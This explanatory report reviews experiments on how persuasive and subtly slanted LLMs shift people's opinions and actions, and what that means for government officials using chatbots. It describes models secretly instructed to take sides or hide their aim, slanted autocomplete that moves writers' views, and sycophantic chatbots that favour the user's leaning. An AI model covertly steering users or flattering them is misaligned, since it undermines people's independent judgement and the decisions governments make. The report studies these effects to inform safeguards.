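Campaigns often try to change people's opinions in order to get them to act. In their two petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a persuasive model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. In the contest with human experts, participants who could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children gave about 15 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 than after talking to professional fundraisers. About four and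 a half months later, when participants received a new bonus, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

In both petition experiments, a chatbot's effect on attitudes had little correlation with its effect on signing (r = 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first and r = 0.18 across eight strategies in the second). Prompting the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

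The two effects also came mainly from different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who already had. A chatbot can be good at changing people's minds without being especially good at getting sympathizers to act, or vice versa.

The increase in signing is more certain than the lack of correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on actions. Eight or even 15 conditions are few for estimating a correlation, and the strategies differed so little in their effect on signing that there was little variation to explain. The two kinds of effect may therefore still be related.

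### What weakens the influence

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced the average shift in their views and made complete changes of mind rarer. The 2,144 American participants talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who first read the stronger of the study's warnings. The stronger warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40).

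Warned participants didn't ignore the chatbot. They wrote more and argued back more.

The warning also had a drawback, because the model had instructions to stay truthful and was defending the consensus among economists. Warning people about bias can make them more resistant to corrections as well as to propaganda, and campaigners could use such warnings to discredit accurate information they dislike.

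Telling people that they are talking to an AI does much less. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 UK adults, using a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 among those who did. The label added almost no information, since at least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot.

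A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. They also argued back more and judged the campaign's methods less acceptable. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and they measured the change in support from before the chat to after it. Every group had a persuasive conversation, so there was no control group. The difference between the groups is therefore more informative than the size of any one shift.

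Participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but their preferences still shifted.

### What carries over to unintended slant

These experiments show how much models can shift people's views when told to persuade. The default models in DeliberationBench produced smaller shifts. An assistant that hasn't been told to argue for a position will usually mention arguments on both sides, and it has no instruction to keep answering objections until the user gives way.

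The information mechanism may carry over better than the size of the effects. If people respond mainly to the facts they receive, a slanted selection of facts could matter more than slanted rhetoric. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied the balance of facts in an otherwise neutral answer. It fits Fisher and colleagues' finding that their slanted and neutral models differed in framing but not significantly in use of persuasion techniques. Rand made a similar point about the persuasion experiments, telling AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

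For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose an assistant mentions six facts in favour of a proposal and two against it. If opposing facts cancel out and each remaining fact moves opinion by 0.3 points, the answer would shift the user by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points. Both assumptions are doubtful, since the 0.3 figure comes from one-sided conversations and some facts matter far more than others. A proper test would keep the total number and accuracy of the facts the same and vary only how many supported each side.

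Disclosure transfers less well to unintended slant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show people the chatbot's instructions because someone had written them. When the slant is unintended, there are no such instructions to reveal, so a provider could only warn users that the model tends to lean one way. That is closer to the bias warning, which had a smaller effect and also weakened accurate corrections.

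Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also doubt that people would hold long political conversations with an AI unpaid. Their participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic payment, and they averaged seven, which suggests some real interest. But they had already agreed to take part, whereas a campaign's chatbot would first have to get people's attention. This matters less for an ordinary assistant, because its users start the conversation themselves. A slant in its answers might move each user only slightly, but it would reach people who would never choose to debate a campaign's chatbot.

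## What this implies for governments that use LLMs on policy

Far fewer government officials than members of the public use chatbots, but the answers officials get can affect laws and budgets. How much a political slant matters in government depends on what officials use the models for and whether anyone there can notice it.

### How officials use the models

The UK is more open about its use of LLMs than most countries. Its government built Redbox, a chatbot that helped civil servants research topics and summarize documents. Redbox had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025, who sent it about 30,000 messages a week, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland. Commercial products then overtook it. Many departments got Microsoft's Copilot Chat free, the Cabinet Office chose Google's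 Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants. Redbox closed in December 2025. By then, the Department for Business and Trade had turned its own version into a separate tool, Assist, which analyses documents, drafts text and searches government sources and the web.

In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has described trying an AI tool on a pension bill and being astonished by its suggestions, which went as far as specific wording. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, particularly Claude. He gives the model unsorted thoughts, asks it to structure them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the result and repeats this four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots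 in his capacity as minister, which is consistent with his account only if the use he described was not part of his work as minister.

Other governments keep patchy records too. Thomas reported in November that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify the output (*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026). The political pressure is to use AI more. Koopman reported that the UK's AI minister had ordered changes to guidance that urged officials to limit their use of AI (*AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, 2026).

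Also in November, Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, but that nobody had used its suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026). Experiments on writing assistants give reason to be cautious about that reassurance.

### Drafting with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran an early experiment with GPT-3, a model now long obsolete. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, while the others had an assistant that suggested the next few sentences and was secretly instructed to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue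 that it is good for society. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of them said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of standardized testing. Writers who saw them ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a scale from 1 to 5, or roughly 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions.

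A third group read the model's arguments as a plain list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the suggestions seem to have an effect beyond the information in them. The second experiment used GPT-4 and measured opinions weeks in advance. The suggestions were liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on fracking and votes for felons, according to Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026). People's opinions moved towards the model's side on these topics too, while the control group's didn't. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

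One explanation is that the suggestions arrive before the writer has finished thinking. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 participants and analysed the logs of 1,291 more. Writers often judged the model's ideas before they had worked out their own, then elaborated on the model's. A topic was more likely to appear in an essay if the model had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had copied. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit. Similarly, suggestions could change what a speech is about even if the aide writing it rejects every suggested line.

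These assistants were instructed to take a side, and inline suggestions are not quite how an official uses Copilot to draft a brief. Ordinary drafting has a different problem, which does not require a partisan slant. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers made changes only 23 percent of the time, mostly small ones, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases.

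Readers who did not know which texts were written with AI help judged the same writers to be 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI-assisted texts. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained 2.6.

This matters for advice to ministers, because how sure an official sounds is part of the advice. A minister reading two AI-assisted briefs may no longer be able to tell which author had doubts. Officials could also misjudge what people think if citizens use AI to write their responses to public consultations. Both are inferences from a study of political opinion paragraphs, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more carefully when the stakes are higher. In a further experiment, the AI-written paragraphs persuaded readers more than the human ones by 1.4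 points on average. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and there was no clear advantage where it had changed little.

### Asking a model what the evidence supports

An LLM's assessment of evidence can vary with the politician it is written for, even though assessment looks safer than drafting because the official is asking for a judgement rather than an argument. AlgorithmWatch tested this with prompts of the kind officials might write. In one, a policy analyst asked for replies to two politicians' offices about AI regulation, each with an evidence-based assessment. The reply to Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD concluded with medium confidence that the evidence better supported strong regulation, while the reply to Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU concluded, also with medium confidence, that it better supported caution.

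The party affiliation may not have caused the reversal. Esken's email mentioned her office's worry about market concentration, and Merz's mentioned his office's worry about the cost of compliance, so the model could have been responding to those worries. The distinction may not matter much to a department, since a real request would usually contain both an affiliation and a worry, but the test doesn't show that changing only the name would cause the reversal.

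A second test isolated its variable better, because the researchers asked for a rating of a single argument for nuclear power and changed only the organization credited with it. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when it was credited to an economics institute at a Swiss university and 0.58 when it was credited to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model's stated reason for the lower score was that such a source was implausible. Many people would instead conclude that an argument good enough to convince an opponent must be strong. AlgorithmWatch presents these as examples from small-scale tests, and in other cases similar changes made no difference.

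*Framing the Narrative* shows that such shifts are common across ten models and ten political topics. Replacing one contested term with another, such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", produced an average gap of 0.74 points between answers on a five-point scale. Building a political assumption into the question, such as that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it contributes to growth, produced a gap of 1.14 points. Part of that larger gap may be reasonable, because a question about pressure on services raises a different consideration from one about growth. Telling the models that the user was liberal or conservative also moved their answers towards the user's side.

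Officials bring their department's vocabulary and their government's stated priorities into their prompts, so those working for a right-wing government may receive right-leaning assessments from a model that leans left on a questionnaire. Officials also choose how to feed documents to a model. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, ran 63 United Nations texts through four methods of analysis and found no technical criterion for choosing between them, though the choice shapes the evidence a government acts on.

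Ignorance of political context may be a bigger problem than political slant when governments use LLMs on policy. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the likely official justification. The best models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real one. They did well on standard bills, such as those that adopt EU rules, but invented plausible reasons for bills with an unusual political history. Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of context is a greater risk than a stable ideological bias. However, their test is much better at detecting ignorance than bias, because a model's own slant is unlikely to show when it is guessing someone else's reasons.

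### Does an agreeable model make views more extreme?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite initial leanings closer together, contrary to the natural fear that sycophancy entrenches each official in her own view. Their 1,500 participants faced decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including investing money, sharing it with others and supporting public policies. They first said which way they were leaning, then some of them discussed the decision with the chatbot. It gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but still narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent had expected the gap to widen.

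This is probably because even a flattering answer contains points the user had not considered. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. Sycophancy still had a downside, because a version prompted to be more sycophantic left the gap about the same as with no chat.

This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy drives people to extremes, but not against the possibility that a model pushes all users in the same direction. Such a model would also bring opposing sides closer together, and on a question of values its slant could not be detected by measuring accuracy.

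### Do the results carry over to officials?

The experiments above tested members of the public, and none randomly assigned serving officials to slanted or neutral models. In the closest task, Fisher and colleagues had people play a mayor dividing a budget, but the players had no department, no record to defend and no money to lose.

The effects may be smaller on officials. Slanted models influenced people most on unfamiliar subjects, and a tax official knows a lot about tax. Several people also read a policy brief, and some may want to find fault with it. But officials change jobs and get urgent questions on subjects new to them, which is when they are most tempted to use a chatbot.

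Expertise is also less protective than experts tend to believe. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) collects examples from other professions. Estate agents given a manipulated listing price relied on it as much as students did, but mostly denied it. When 50 professional readers of mammograms used a computer aid, the six most skilled became worse at spotting difficult cancers. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Requarth chose these cases to support his argument, so they show that expertise can fail but not how often. He also notes that nobody has tracked scientists using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

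Deadlines probably increase the influence of slanted output. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's effect on what people wrote was almost twice as large among the fastest writers as among those who took four to six minutes. The writers chose their own pace, so haste may not be the cause, and the slower group was still clearly affected. The effect of repeated use is harder to predict. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further away from their initial leanings, which might mean that regular users learn more from the information or that they defer more to the AI.

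Slanted LLM output probably influences officials too, though probably not by the same percentages as paid online participants. A department could test this with a simple trial that randomly gives officials a neutral or a slanted assistant for a practice brief, has them finish it under normal review, and asks outside readers to judge the recommendations.

### When a whole department uses one model

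A slant too small to notice in any single brief can still matter if all officials share it, because it doesn't cancel out across the group. Suppose 25 officials each assess a proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Their own leanings vary independently and average out to neutral, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Much of this variation cancels out when their assessments are averaged, so the standard deviation of the group's average is only 10 ÷ √25 = 2 points.

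If all 25 use a model that pushes each of them 3 points in favour, the pushes don't cancel out, and the average moves by the full 3 points. The chance of ending up in favour rises from 50 to about 62 percent for one official, which nobody would notice, but to about 93 percent for the average of the group. The same arithmetic applies to one official who writes 25 briefs on different questions, if the model pushes them all the same way.

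The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the model pushing every official the same way. If the model instead leans towards what each official already thinks, opposite pushes largely cancel out in the average, though each official gets a more one-sided answer. Real models seem to do some of both. Using several models would help only if their slants differed, and the six in DeliberationBench had very similar effects on opinion.

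### Human advisers are slanted too

Ministers have always taken advice from people with political views, including party staff, lobbyists and think tanks. AlgorithmWatch concedes that bias and hidden influence in government existed before chatbots. Human slants don't reliably cancel out either. If the correlation between any two of the 25 officials' leanings were just 0.1, the standard deviation of their average would be 3.7 points instead of 2. A department that recruits people with similar educations and politics may have a larger shared lean than any model would add.

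The fair comparison for a slanted model is with whatever it replaces. A mildly slanted summary that mentions both sides is an improvement if an official would otherwise have relied on a single lobbyist's briefing, but the same summary may well not be an improvement if it replaces a meeting between two colleagues who disagree.

Lucau and Voicu point to a difference between advisers and models that remains despite this argument. A politician can look at an adviser's record and affiliations and discount the advice accordingly, but cannot inspect what shaped a model's answers, and those answers may change with the next version. A minister who knows that her adviser used to work for a trade union knows roughly which way to correct, but she doesn't know this for a chatbot that leans left on one wording and right on another. Good public testing could narrow this gap, since anyone can ask a model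 the same question a hundred times, which is not practical with an adviser.

### Rules for buying models and rules for using them

The United States has tried to limit slant through its purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Neutral here means that developers have not intentionally built partisan judgements into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put these principles into contracts, obtain documentation from vendors and give users a way to report outputs that break the rules.

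The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, objected that large contracts would push companies to build the government's preferences into products that everyone uses. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, which is odd for a standard of neutrality. The experiments suggest more practical problems, since a rule about intentional slant does not cover unintended slant, and a model that passes a neutrality test can still give a partisan answer when an official asks a loaded question.

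In AlgorithmWatch's June 2026 guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh focus instead on the user. They propose that one named person should answer for how a chatbot influenced a piece of work and keep a short record of what they accepted or challenged, which someone else then checks. They also recommend swap tests, in which the official repeats a prompt with a different audience, concern or source and sees whether the conclusion changes. If several colleagues get similar answers, they should treat this as shared influence, not as agreement. AlgorithmWatch anticipates the objection that these steps add work for people who turned to a chatbot to save time. Helming and Marsh illustrate the procedure with an invented transport brief, and its value in a real department is still open to question.

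Swap tests have a sound basis, because *Framing the Narrative* used essentially the same method to expose shifts in models' answers. But they cannot reveal a slant that stays the same whoever asks. To detect that, an official needs a source outside the model, such as briefs written by people on each side.

The evidence for other safeguards is mixed, and those easiest to implement do worst. Warnings made a chatbot less persuasive in one experiment on economic beliefs, but in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in users' views. When Röttger and colleagues showed writers pop-up notices, including one about AI's tendency to make opinions seem more extreme, the writers edited no more than before. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance made no clear difference either.

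Generating several drafts and automatically choosing the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's own stance did reduce the exaggeration, by 55 percent. But writers then preferred the AI text to their own in only 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent, partly, it seems, because the drafts also sounded less confident and clear. A vendor competing for users therefore has little reason to offer this method, but a government could require it in a contract.

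Governments could also ask officials to write down their own view before consulting a model, as Mor Naaman, the Cornell study's senior author, told Science News he does. This may keep the model from setting the agenda, but it is unlikely to be enough. Every writer in Röttger and colleagues' main study had already written a paragraph of their own, and most still preferred the model's. Showing a model's arguments as a separate list, instead of inserting them as people type, has somewhat better support because the list shifted opinions less in the Cornell experiment.

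None of these measures would detect the common push in the example of the 25 officials. To find it, someone would have to compare many officials' prompts and outputs, which is difficult in a ministry that does not centrally record which documents involved AI.
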